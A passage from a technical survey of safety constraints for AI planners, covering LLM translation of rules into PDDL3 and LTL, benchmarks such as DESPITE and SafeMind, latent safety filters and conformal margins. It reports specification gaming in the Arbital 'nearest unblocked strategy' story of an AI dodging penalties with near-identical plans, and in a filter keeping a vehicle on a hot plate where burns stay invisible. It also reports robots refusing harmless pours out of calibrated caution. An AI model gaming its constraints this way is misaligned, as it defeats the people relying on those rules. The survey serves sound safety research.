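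That guarantee covers the symbolic plan, not its execution. Xu and colleagues gave a desktop robot arm 30 tasks with stacked blocks. The validator accepted 19 plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. In the other five, it placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. The validator also depended on another language model, which had written the PDDL3 problem from photographs and a safety rule in English. If that model had mistranslated the rule, the validator would have checked plans against the wrong constraint.

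### When the language model writes the rule

Suppose a user says, "Don't leave the marks readable." A language model could translate this in two ways:

```
(always (not (readable grades)))
(at end (not (readable grades)))
```

Both formulas are correct PDDL3, and a planner can enforce either. But the second allows the plan that exposes the marks, prints them and protects them again. If the user meant the first, no later check will reveal the mistake.

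How accurately language models translate English constraints into formal logic depends heavily on the sentences. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested translation into linear temporal logic with 1,475 formulas, each described in four English wordings. They counted a translation as correct only if exactly the same sequences of states satisfied it and the original formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 62.8%, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex.

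The formulas in this test were harder than most real safety rules would be, because a program generated them at random and some had temporal operators nested nine deep. Some of the English paraphrases also lowered scores. When reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, the average score rose by about 9 percentage points. But the test used placeholders such as `prop1`, which made it easier because the language models never had to choose the right predicate.

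*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports about 95% accuracy for its own method on short, regular sentences. Results on less regular sentences are uneven. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six language models translated each of 15 requirements five times. They were right about 75% of the time on average, but the rate for individual requirements ranged from 17% to 100%. Only two of the six models produced a correct formula for the hardest requirement in any of their five attempts, so asking again would often not have helped.

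Forcing a language model to write grammatical formulas doesn't ensure that they have the right meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the small language model Mistral-7B wrote valid syntax 10% of the time on its own and 92.8% with grammar rules and other aids, but only 38.5% of the resulting formulas had the right meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a similar gap for its own system, with 93.7% of formulas well formed and 27.8% correct. Stronger language models make fewer such errors, but the errors matter with any model because a malformed rule stops the planner and alerts the user, while a well-formed but wrong rule does neither.

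Some requests have no correct translation because the domain cannot express them. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes cases in which language models wrote a PDDL goal anyway. The file domain, for example, would not be able to express a rule against using a stolen password, and the right response would be to ask for a new predicate.

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested four language models, both as planners and as writers of formal descriptions in PDDL, PDDL3 and two other languages. For PDDL3, TCORE compiled the constraints away. The study included rules that PDDL3's constraint field cannot express. One requires whoever moves the red block to move the yellow block immediately afterwards. Another limits the height of every stack, which requires a predicate for height. Adding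 a one-sentence constraint roughly halved performance. The researchers checked the resulting plans against human-written PDDL, which could reveal mistranslations.

Many systems lack such an independent reference. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models draft a PDDL domain and problem from an English description. A set of 21 specialised routines then repairs the draft until a planner finds a plan and VAL, a widely used plan validator, accepts it. But VAL tests the plan against the PDDL that the system itself wrote. One routine adds initial facts that seem to be missing. If it added `on-tape(thesis)` by mistake, the planner could return `delete(thesis)` alone and VAL would accept the plan.

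A loop of this kind is also more likely to leave in mistakes that permit harm than mistakes that prevent the task. The repairs continue when an overly strict constraint leaves the problem without a solution, but they stop once the planner finds a plan, even if a constraint is too weak. One routine checks whether the constraints are encoded correctly, but it is also a prompt to a language model.

Bayat and colleagues add a safeguard that does not depend on a language model. A program uses fixed rules to translate the formula back into English, and the user must confirm the translation before the system uses the formula. In the exam marks example, the user would read that the marks must be unreadable at the end and could object that they must never be readable. This works for short rules, but few users could check a formula with nine levels of nesting. Rules that apply to every task need no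 translation if people write them once as constraints in the domain file and the language model supplies only the goals. A mistranslated goal may then waste the agent's time, but any plan for it will still satisfy the constraints.

### Dangers that nobody mentioned

All the tests described so far gave the language model a rule. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests models without giving them one. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks for robots. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table or in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach.

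Each task comes in two versions. The version for the language model contains the actions, the goal and facts such as `child_near(table)`. The version for the checker also has a danger counter, which increases when the robot puts a knife on a table with a child nearby. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. The counter works like a monitoring atom in a compiled constraint, except that it is missing from the language model's version.

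Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models on a hard split of 1,044 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks. It produced dangerous plans on 28.7% of tasks according to the paper's text on the hard split, but 28.3% according to the abstract. The higher figure probably includes the unworkable plans, since the difference is exactly 0.4 points. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning effort, was the safest, completing 81% of tasks safely.

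To separate planning ability from danger avoidance, they also measured what they call safety intention. Before each action in a plan, the checker changes the state so that the action's preconditions are true, and then applies the action's effects, including any danger. A plan that could never work can thus still show whether the language model chose dangerous actions. They found that

S ≈ F × SI,

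where S is the share of tasks completed safely, F the share completed at all, and SI the share of plans that avoid danger in this altered test. For GPT-5, 99.5% × 81.4% gives 81.0%, which matches the measured value.

The formula fits all 23 language models closely, partly because S is by definition F times the share of workable plans that are safe. That share is almost the same as SI when nearly all plans work, and both sides of the formula are close to zero when almost none do. Models between these extremes test the formula better, and for them the product is too high. For Llama 3.1 405B, it predicts 27.3%, while the measured value is 21.6%. One likely reason is that the safe plan typically needs an extra action, which gives a weak planner another chance to make a mistake.

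The separate measurements are more useful than their product. Among 18 open-source language models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in F but only 4.5 in SI. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. The only models with an SI above 57% were three proprietary reasoning models, which scored 71% to 81%. All 23 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

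GPT-5 safely completed 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers, but only 63.5% of those with social dangers, such as interrupting a church service. Across seven language models, harm to surrounding objects was missed more often than harm to people.

The benchmark's judgements of danger are open to dispute. A language model drafted the danger conditions, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. One published example labels pouring cleaning fluid onto a rag as the dangerous way to clean a television and spraying the screen directly as the safe way, although manufacturers usually advise against spraying the screen.

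The language models did not see the danger conditions in any of the main paper's experiments, so DESPITE cannot show how often a model would break a stated rule, such as one against leaving knives near children. A validator given only the language model's version of the task would not help, because it would accept the plan that leaves the knife on the table. A symbolic planner given that version would usually return the same plan because it is shorter. Avoiding 81% of unstated dangers is a poor safety record, but a symbolic planner could not do as well from the same description.

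Some tasks in *SafeMind* (2025) state a rule, for example that the robot must pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. In others, the instruction is harmless but the picture shows a danger, such as a cat inside the microwave that the robot has to turn on. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a safety violation for GPT-4o alone and for SafeMindAgent, a system built around GPT-4o.

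| Task | GPT-4o alone | SafeMindAgent |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction states a safety rule | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| The robot must find a safe order for the steps | 61.1% | 78.5% |
| The picture shows a danger | 19.1% | 72.8% |
| The instruction itself is dangerous | 10.3% | 58.1% |

All seven language models in the study were much safer when the instruction stated the rule. The tasks with and without a stated rule also differ in other ways, and GPT-4, not a formal checker, judged the answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap agrees with the results from SLoSa and DESPITE. Breaking a stated rule and missing an unstated danger are separate failures, and a validator with the right constraint prevents only the first.

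SafeMindAgent checks for danger at several stages. Its last check, the Action-Safe module, compares the proposed actions with the safety rules before the robot carries them out, and sends the plan back if it finds a violation. A language model makes this comparison, so the check can fail in ways that a symbolic validator cannot. The rules come from the instruction and from a store of 300 written warnings, such as not to put electronic devices near water. SafeMindAgent therefore handles many unstated dangers by turning them into stated rules. The researchers took the 300 warnings from benchmark tasks that they left out of the test, so the scores provide little evidence of how well it handles kinds of danger that nobody has written down.

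## Constraints on planners with neural world models

A language model can name the steps of a task, but a robot also has to predict what each movement will do, for example how rice leaves a bottle as it tilts. Few people could write these effects in PDDL. A neural world model learns them from recordings of camera images and the robot's actions. An encoder turns each image into a latent state z, a vector of numbers that represents the situation. A dynamics model f then predicts the next latent state, f(z, a), from z and an action a. The function f has the same form as the transition function of classical planning, except that nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers in z.

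### Searching through latent states

The user usually gives the goal as a picture, which the encoder also turns into a latent state. The planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that state. A robot can push an object any distance in any direction, so the planner samples actions because it cannot try them all. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a common procedure, the cross-entropy method. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, predicts the result of each and keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal. It fits a distribution to those 30 and draws the next 300 from it. After 30 rounds it returns the mean of the last distribution. Many robots carry out only the first part of such a plan, then take a new picture and plan again.

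A symbolic planner checks an `always` constraint by looking up atoms in each state, but a latent state contains no atoms. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses latent states of 544 numbers, and training a world model does not dedicate any one of them to a fact such as whether a bag has spilled. The constraint must therefore be expressed through a classifier ℓ, a separate network trained on images labelled safe or unsafe. ℓ(z) is negative if the classifier labels the latent state z forbidden and positive otherwise. The constraint becomes ℓ(z) ≥ 0 for every predicted state.

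The labels give the classifier an intended meaning, which the unnamed atoms of a system like LatPlan lack, but the classifier can still be wrong. The guarantee for closed domains rests on six premises. Those about the initial state, the effects and the formula now depend on an encoder, a dynamics model and a classifier, all trained on a limited set of recordings.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

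Checking the next state is not enough for a moving robot. A car one metre from a wall has not hit it, but at high speed no steering or braking will help. The latent safety filters that Nakamura and colleagues introduced handle such cases with a value function V, which satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}.

V(z) is the lowest value that ℓ will reach from z onwards if the robot always acts as safely as it can. If V(z) is negative, the robot will enter a forbidden state whatever it does. For example, if ℓ(z) = 0.5 and the robot's two actions lead to states where V is −0.3 and −0.1, then V(z) = min{0.5, −0.1} = −0.1. The current state is permitted, but the robot can't avoid entering a forbidden one later.

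The filter checks actions that some other controller proposes. If V(f(z, a)) is above a threshold, the robot carries out a. Otherwise the filter replaces a with the action that has the highest value. Regression provides a similar check for a symbolic planner, but it covers only the next step, whereas V covers all later steps too.

Computing V exactly is infeasible with hundreds of dimensions, so developers approximate it by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the world model predicts. To make the calculation converge, they use a discounted version,

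V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))},

with γ below 1. A low γ can hide a danger. In the example, γ = 0.8 gives 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02, which wrongly marks the state as safe, while γ = 0.9999 leaves the value at about −0.1.

V also inherits errors from the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) points out that a world model can hallucinate in situations its training data did not cover. The filter then overestimates safety and may fail to prevent even familiar kinds of failure. The method is also limited to `always` constraints. Checking a rule like `sometime-before` requires a record of the past, and nothing ensures that a latent state keeps one.

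### A constraint given as a picture

An ordinary latent safety filter enforces only the constraint it was trained on. If a robot has learned not to sweep chocolates into the left corner of a table, it needs a new classifier and a new value function V before it can avoid the right corner. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint at run time with a picture of the outcome to avoid.

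The encoder turns this picture into a latent state c. An additional network p, the projector, maps latent states to vectors that are similar when two situations are alike in the respect that matters. AnySafe then replaces the classifier with

ℓ(z; c) = −sim(p(z), p(c)),

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A state is forbidden if ℓ(z; c) ≤ δ, which means that it resembles the picture too closely. During training, the program picks random images from the recordings as constraints and learns a value function V(z; c) with the constraint as a second input. At run time, the filter blocks an action if V(f(z, a); c) ≤ δ.

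In a simulation, AnySafe's fallback policy kept a car out of the forbidden region in 92.4% of runs that started from a safe state. A filter trained for one fixed region did so in 90.8%, so the added flexibility did not measurably reduce the success rate. Without the projector, AnySafe's rate was 83.6%. On a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, AnySafe also detected a forbidden region between two others, which three separately trained filters all failed to detect.

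AnySafe limits which constraints a user can specify. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on the positions of objects, so a picture of chocolates in a corner forbids chocolates in that corner. If the user meant the same picture to forbid the brush from touching the edge of the table, AnySafe would enforce the wrong rule. It also accepts only constraints like the images in its training data. Its developers calibrate δ for the similarity measure but apply it to V, assuming that V's own errors are small.

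### Written rules for a robot arm

A picture can't express an exception or a permission. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros et al., 2026) keeps the rules in writing and connects them to latent states through probes, small networks that each read one fact from those states.

In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and has to reach the opposite one, so the direct route crosses the centre. The cube may enter the centre only after a sign turns green. When the sign turns yellow, the cube must visit a yellow cell. If it gets there without having entered the centre, the sign turns green. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm has to stop. In PDDL3, this would roughly be a `sometime-before` constraint requiring the cube to visit the yellow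 cell before the centre.

Another rule applies after a violation and requires a cube in the forbidden centre to move to the nearest legal cell. PDDL3 has no equivalent, because a plan that breaks a hard `always` constraint is invalid. Waldner and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic, a language for obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another.

The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three deep. For each push, the world model predicts the next latent state, and a probe reads the cube's position from it. The planner cuts off the branch if the rules in force forbid that position. It carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, then replans from a new camera image.

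The experiment compared this rule-following agent with three others. One ignored the rules, one received a penalty for each violation equivalent to half a cell of distance from the goal, and one followed the rules using the cube's true position from the simulator. Each agent attempted 50 variations of each of the eight tasks, for 400 runs per agent.

The rule-following agent kept the law in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the agent without rules. It reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, against 99.8% for the agent without rules, partly because a violation turns the sign red and stops the arm. Perception caused most of the violations, since the agent given true positions kept the law in 93% of runs. When the planner treated the cube as 4 cm larger on every side, the rule-following agent kept the law in 88.7% of runs and also reached the goal more often.

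The agent responded to changes in the rules. It pushed the cube into the centre on 7.4% of opportunities when the rules forbade it and on 53.5% when the sign allowed it. In a second experiment, the rules changed partway through the run to forbid the centre again. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs, and in 114 of those 152 the agent had moved it out by the next step.

The combined error of the world model and the probe averaged 3.1 cm. One error in ten was above 6.7 cm, and one in a hundred was above 19 cm, more than the width of a cell. These errors also wrongly triggered the rule for repairing violations. It fired 129 times for the rule-following agent, including 68 times when the cube was not in the centre.

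Even with perfect perception, the rule "keep out of the centre cell" would be ambiguous. It could apply to the middle of the cube or to all of it, and to the whole path or only to where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading, counting only this rule. The table shows the share of runs that obeyed it.

| Reading of the rule | Agent without rules | Agent with penalties | Rule-following agent |
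|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the cube, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| Middle of the cube, whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Whole cube, whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

All four readings are faithful to the sentence, but the rule-following agent's score varies by 32 percentage points depending on which one is used. A person drafting the rule would probably never think to choose between them, so the engineer who writes the check makes the choice.

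### What the sensors do not record

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied robots whose sensors do not measure the quantity that a safety constraint restricts, and distinguished two problems. With an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the current state is forbidden. With a prediction gap, the observations reveal a failure once it has happened but do not let the robot foresee it.

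In one test of an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The constraint was to keep the wax at or below 72°C, and the safety filter was supposed to lift the pan in time. It did so in all 20 trials when it had both a thermal camera and a colour camera, but failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials when it had only the colour camera.

The problem would have been hard to see from ordinary accuracy alone. A classifier using the colour images was right 87.0% of the time, but most images showed safe wax. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 62.6%. By another estimate, the colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, and the thermal images removed 80%.

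In a simulated version of this situation, a vehicle heats up while it stands on a hot plate, but it looks burnt in colour images only after it has left. The filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where no burn would ever be visible. With heat images added, the filter drove the vehicle off before it overheated.

A robot may not need the extra sensor after training. In another version of the wax test, the world model received only colour images as input but was trained to predict thermal images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. It had learned that lifting helps but still couldn't measure the heat.

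To test for a prediction gap, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera clearly showed spilled grains but not what was in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill chance below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once.

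### Split conformal prediction

A planner can allow for such errors with a margin, which split conformal prediction derives from errors on data not used in training. Suppose a developer records 99 pushes and measures how far the cube ends up from its predicted position each time. For an allowed failure rate of 5%, the developer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 3 cm, the planner assumes the cube could be anywhere within 3 cm of its predicted position.

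This works because, if a hundredth push comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the original errors only if it takes one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with n errors and an allowed failure rate α, the developer takes the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. A failure rate of 5% needs at least 19 errors, because with only 18 the formula gives position 19.

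The method requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely, but it does not require an accurate world model. The 5% failure rate is an average over all situations, so the rate could be 1% in daylight and 20% at dusk.

A poor model needs a wide margin, which can make the task impossible. In Waldner and colleagues' grid, the strip between the centre cell and the outer edge is 13.3 cm wide and the cube takes up 9 cm, leaving 4.3 cm, just enough for their 4 cm margin. Even an allowed failure rate of 10% would require a margin of about 6.7 cm, and the cube could not then pass the centre.

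Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used the method to decide when the robot may pour. They set a limit on the predicted chance of a spill, based on 50 recorded spills and a target of 12% missed spills. The limit was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the one with touch. With either model, the robot poured from a full bottle in 14% of trials, close to the target. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the robot poured in 60% of trials with touch but only 18% without it. Calibration does not supply the information that touch provides, so the colour-only robot became safer mainly by refusing to pour.

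### How small errors add up

A low failure rate per step can still produce a high failure rate over a whole plan. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a violation that the check misses. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one missed violation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, over 20 steps and about 63% over 100 steps.

Real errors are rarely independent. For example, a smear on the lens affects every image. Even when errors are related, the union bound limits their total probability over 20 steps to 20 × 1% = 20%. A developer who wants at most 5% over 20 steps can therefore allow 0.25% per step, but calibrating such a low rate takes at least 399 recorded errors.

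### JEPA-Shield

A planner can avoid this sum by calibrating whole trajectories. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does this for vehicles that park themselves using an overhead camera. It also moves the constraint out of latent space. One network converts the predicted latent states into positions and headings, and another marks obstacles in the current image, so the planner can check for collisions with ordinary geometry.

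For each of 1,000 recorded manoeuvres, the calibration takes the largest error at any step after rescaling. For an allowed failure rate of 5%, the 951st smallest of these values determines the margins. Because each value covers a whole manoeuvre, the vehicle stays within the margins at every step with a probability of at least 95%, without any need to add up failure probabilities for individual steps. The margins form a tube around the predicted path. The planner keeps the longest initial part of a plan for which the tube satisfies all constraints and the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards.

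Kim, Yuceel and colleagues prove that the vehicle then satisfies the constraints with a probability of at least 95%, under these assumptions:

- The chosen plan is exchangeable with the recorded manoeuvres.
- The vehicle has a safe way to stop at the outset.
- The constraint check never underestimates an obstacle.
- The vehicle carries out the plan without replanning.

The planner divides its actions into 0.2-second blocks, and the result covers only the end of each block. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the vehicle can travel 30 cm during a block.

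The system was tested on 96 parking tasks in each of three simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks in which the vehicle parked without any violation.

| Planner | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car in a photorealistic car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for low predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| JEPA-Shield without the error margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
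| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full system had no violations in 288 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Without the shield, 34.4% of the runs with a trailer were unsafe. The planner with penalties broke a constraint in 41.7% of the runs with a trailer, so a soft constraint on a learned prediction gave little protection.

These results are better than the proof implies, because the vehicles replanned. One successful run with a trailer took 25.4 seconds, with a new plan every 0.2 seconds, or 127 plans. If each plan is allowed a 5% failure rate, the proof gives no useful bound on the chance that the whole run fails.

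### Pixels to Proofs

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the constraint in latent space and calibrates the prediction error at each step. This suits tasks such as moving a rope, where a short list of positions can't describe the state. Its planner, SLS², divides the allowed failure rate δ equally among the T steps of a plan, giving each step δ/T. The calibrated error at each step defines an ellipsoid around the prediction. By the union bound, the chance that any of the T errors falls outside its ellipsoid is at most δ.

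Along with the plan, SLS² computes a controller that corrects deviations as they arise, and a tube of latent states that the robot could reach with errors inside the ellipsoids. By the paper's theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the error at each step is exchangeable with the calibration errors, that the ellipsoids used in planning contain the calibrated ones, and that the controller, which relies on a linear approximation of the dynamics, works for every error within them.

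SLS² looks for plans whose tube stays entirely within the states that a classifier rates as safe. The theorem does not cover the classifier's mistakes. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately on images of violations, so the chance that the robot breaks the real constraint can exceed δ.

The experiments consisted of about 35 trials on each of three simulated tasks. A two-joint arm had to keep one joint out of a range of angles, a gripper had to keep a cube low, and two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the share of trials without a violation.

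| Planner | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| The same constraints without tubes | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.1% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |

The tubes clearly help, although the researchers trained the competing safety filter themselves and may not have achieved its best performance. The theorem contributes less than the results suggest. For the rope, the allowed failure rate was 40%, so at best the theorem guarantees that the state stays in the tube 60% of the time. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix it comes from the same expert runs used to train the world model. If the two sets overlap, the calibrated errors are probably too small, because a network usually predicts its training data better than new data.

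### When new errors differ from the calibrated ones

All of these guarantees assume that errors during use resemble those in the calibration data. The search can violate this assumption by favouring plans whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In one task that Tian and colleagues tested, longer planning lowered the success rate from 56% to 39% while the predicted results kept improving. A safety filter also changes the data when it intervenes, and the calibration runs may include no such interventions. The environment may also change after calibration.

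In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the margin while the robot is moving. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder derives from the new image. The filter sets a larger radius around the next prediction when recent errors are larger, and uses the lowest value of V within that radius.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Another filter measured disagreement among several learned predictors, but they all made the same mistake and the car crashed. The adaptive filter detected the errors and steered the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, with delayed camera images. In that test, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

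Their theorem limits how often the error may exceed the radius, but the limit is loose. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. They state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The method also reacts only to errors that have already occurred, so it can't prevent an accident caused by the first bad prediction, such as knocking over a vase.

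## Whether an open-ended planner can be restricted in this way

The learned planners described so far used actions that somebody had chosen for them. A parking vehicle can only steer and change speed, however poor its predictions are. An open-ended planner forms new concepts as it learns and finds new things to do, for example by writing a program or asking a person for help. This makes the six premises of the closed-domain proof harder to satisfy. Nobody can list the actions in advance, as premise 2 requires, or describe their effects, as premise 3 requires. Premise 6, that every trajectory satisfying the constraint avoids the harm, has to hold even for trajectories that nobody has imagined.

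### A similar plan just outside the rule

In the file domain, a sound rule became inadequate when a modeller added the action `encrypt`. An open-ended planner can add such actions by itself, which may lead to what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy".

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on an AI alignment website, describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, its programmers subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which it gives them heroin. The AI then plans to use cocaine, later to use a new drug that is not on any list, and later still to pay people to administer heroin. In general terms, the AI maximises a function Uᵢ and arrives at a plan Xᵢ that people do not want, so the programmers add a penalty Pᵢ. Once the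 AI has discovered more options, the best plan under the new function is some Xᵢ₊₁ that resembles Xᵢ and barely avoids the penalty.

Replacing the penalties with hard constraints would not solve this, because a hard constraint has no effect on a plan that satisfies it. Suppose a planner must free disk space at the lowest cost and can invent its own file operations.

| Rule in force | Cheapest plan that obeys it | Does the whole thesis survive? |
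|---|---|---|
| None | Delete the thesis | No |
| A file with the thesis's name must exist on disk or tape | Empty the file and keep its name | No |
| The file must also contain text | Keep only the first page | No |
| Every byte must be recoverable from disk or tape | Archive the thesis, then delete it | Yes |

The last rule works because it describes the result the user wants. Most of the penalties in the happiness story forbid particular methods, which leaves all others available. A program can check whether every byte of a file is recoverable, but there is no comparable test for whether people are happy in an acceptable way.

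Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem, and they are not equally secure:

- The AI searches for plans that score well on some criterion, so blocking one plan leads it to the next best. This is true of symbolic planners by design. For a trained language model it is an assumption.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to describe every plan that resembles the blocked one. This is false of tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check that no other square works like the centre, and of the file domain with two actions. It is true of an open-ended planner almost by definition.
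- The designers cannot state exactly what they value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning and needs no patches. Whether this precondition holds therefore depends on the condition being protected.

The argument also depends on the next-best plan being harmful, which the preconditions do not ensure. In the original file domain, the next-best plan after `delete(thesis)` was to archive the thesis first, as the user wanted. Arbital's evidence is that businesses often respond to a new law by switching to something its wording doesn't quite cover, though the page concedes that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. The story's bad ending also depends on timing. The programmers catch every early plan before the AI acts on it, and the harm comes only after the AI has become too capable for them to correct.

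In a comment on the page, a reader named Paul objects that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a simple goal minus a list of penalties, so the problem counts against one hopeless design and reveals little about AI in general. The reply is that the disagreement is about whether advanced AI will maximise anything at all over a rich set of options. That is a prediction about future systems, and neither side offers evidence for it. Paul's objection is not reassuring for planners in the ordinary sense, since "reach the goal, but never do this" is close to the design he considers hopeless.

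### When the planner's concepts change

A constraint is a formula over predicates, and it has a meaning only while the planner's model contains them. De Blanc (2011) argues in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the same is true of goals. An agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. A planner that protects the thesis might replace its model of files with a model of data blocks, which several files can share and several machines can hold. It would then face an ontological crisis, because the new model has no proposition `exists(thesis)`.

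De Blanc proposes translating between the agent's old and new models. A map h assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, so the agent can evaluate new states by the old standard. A program searches for h and a second map in the other direction, choosing the pair that makes the two models' predictions of each action's effects and of the sensor readings match as closely as possible.

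In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best map the program found was this:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal is still clear because only cell 5 corresponds to the old right-hand end, but a constraint can become ambiguous. Suppose the rule was never to stand in old cell 3. New cell 4 is clearly forbidden under the map, but the middle cell is forbidden only with a probability of 49.6%. The hard constraint is now probabilistic, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. The agent may enter the middle cell if the cutoff is 50%, but not if it is 49%. The corridor is symmetrical, so its structure gives no reason to prefer either answer.

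De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, but an open-ended planner keeps finding new actions. Because the method compares only the structure of the two models, it cannot distinguish things that behave alike. If a private folder and a public one respond the same way to every action and look the same to the sensors, the map may attach the rule about the private folder to the public one.

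The argument shows that a constraint may lose its meaning, but whether it does depends on how the planner is built. A planner could keep its old concepts and the program that detects them when it adds new ones, much as Waldner and colleagues' robot arm used a probe to read the cube's position from latent states. The constraint then stays well defined, although the old detector may give arbitrary answers in situations its designers never considered. De Blanc also assumes that an agent with fixed concepts would not be very powerful. That may be true of a scientist, but a program that only backs up files can manage with fixed concepts.

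Another option is to state the rule in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this for goals because the agent may manipulate the signal instead of changing the world. Constraints have the same weakness. The simulated vehicle obeyed a rule about what its camera showed by staying on a hot plate, where no burn would ever be visible.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

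The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), tries to provide in the open world the kind of guarantee available in a closed domain. It calls a system "guaranteed safe" if three components produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. In a PDDL3 planner, the corresponding parts are the domain model, the constraints, and the compiler or plan validator.

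The three components can each be weak or strong, and the paper ranks the possibilities.

| Component | Example of a low level | Example of a middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: English text that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
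| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 5: an automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

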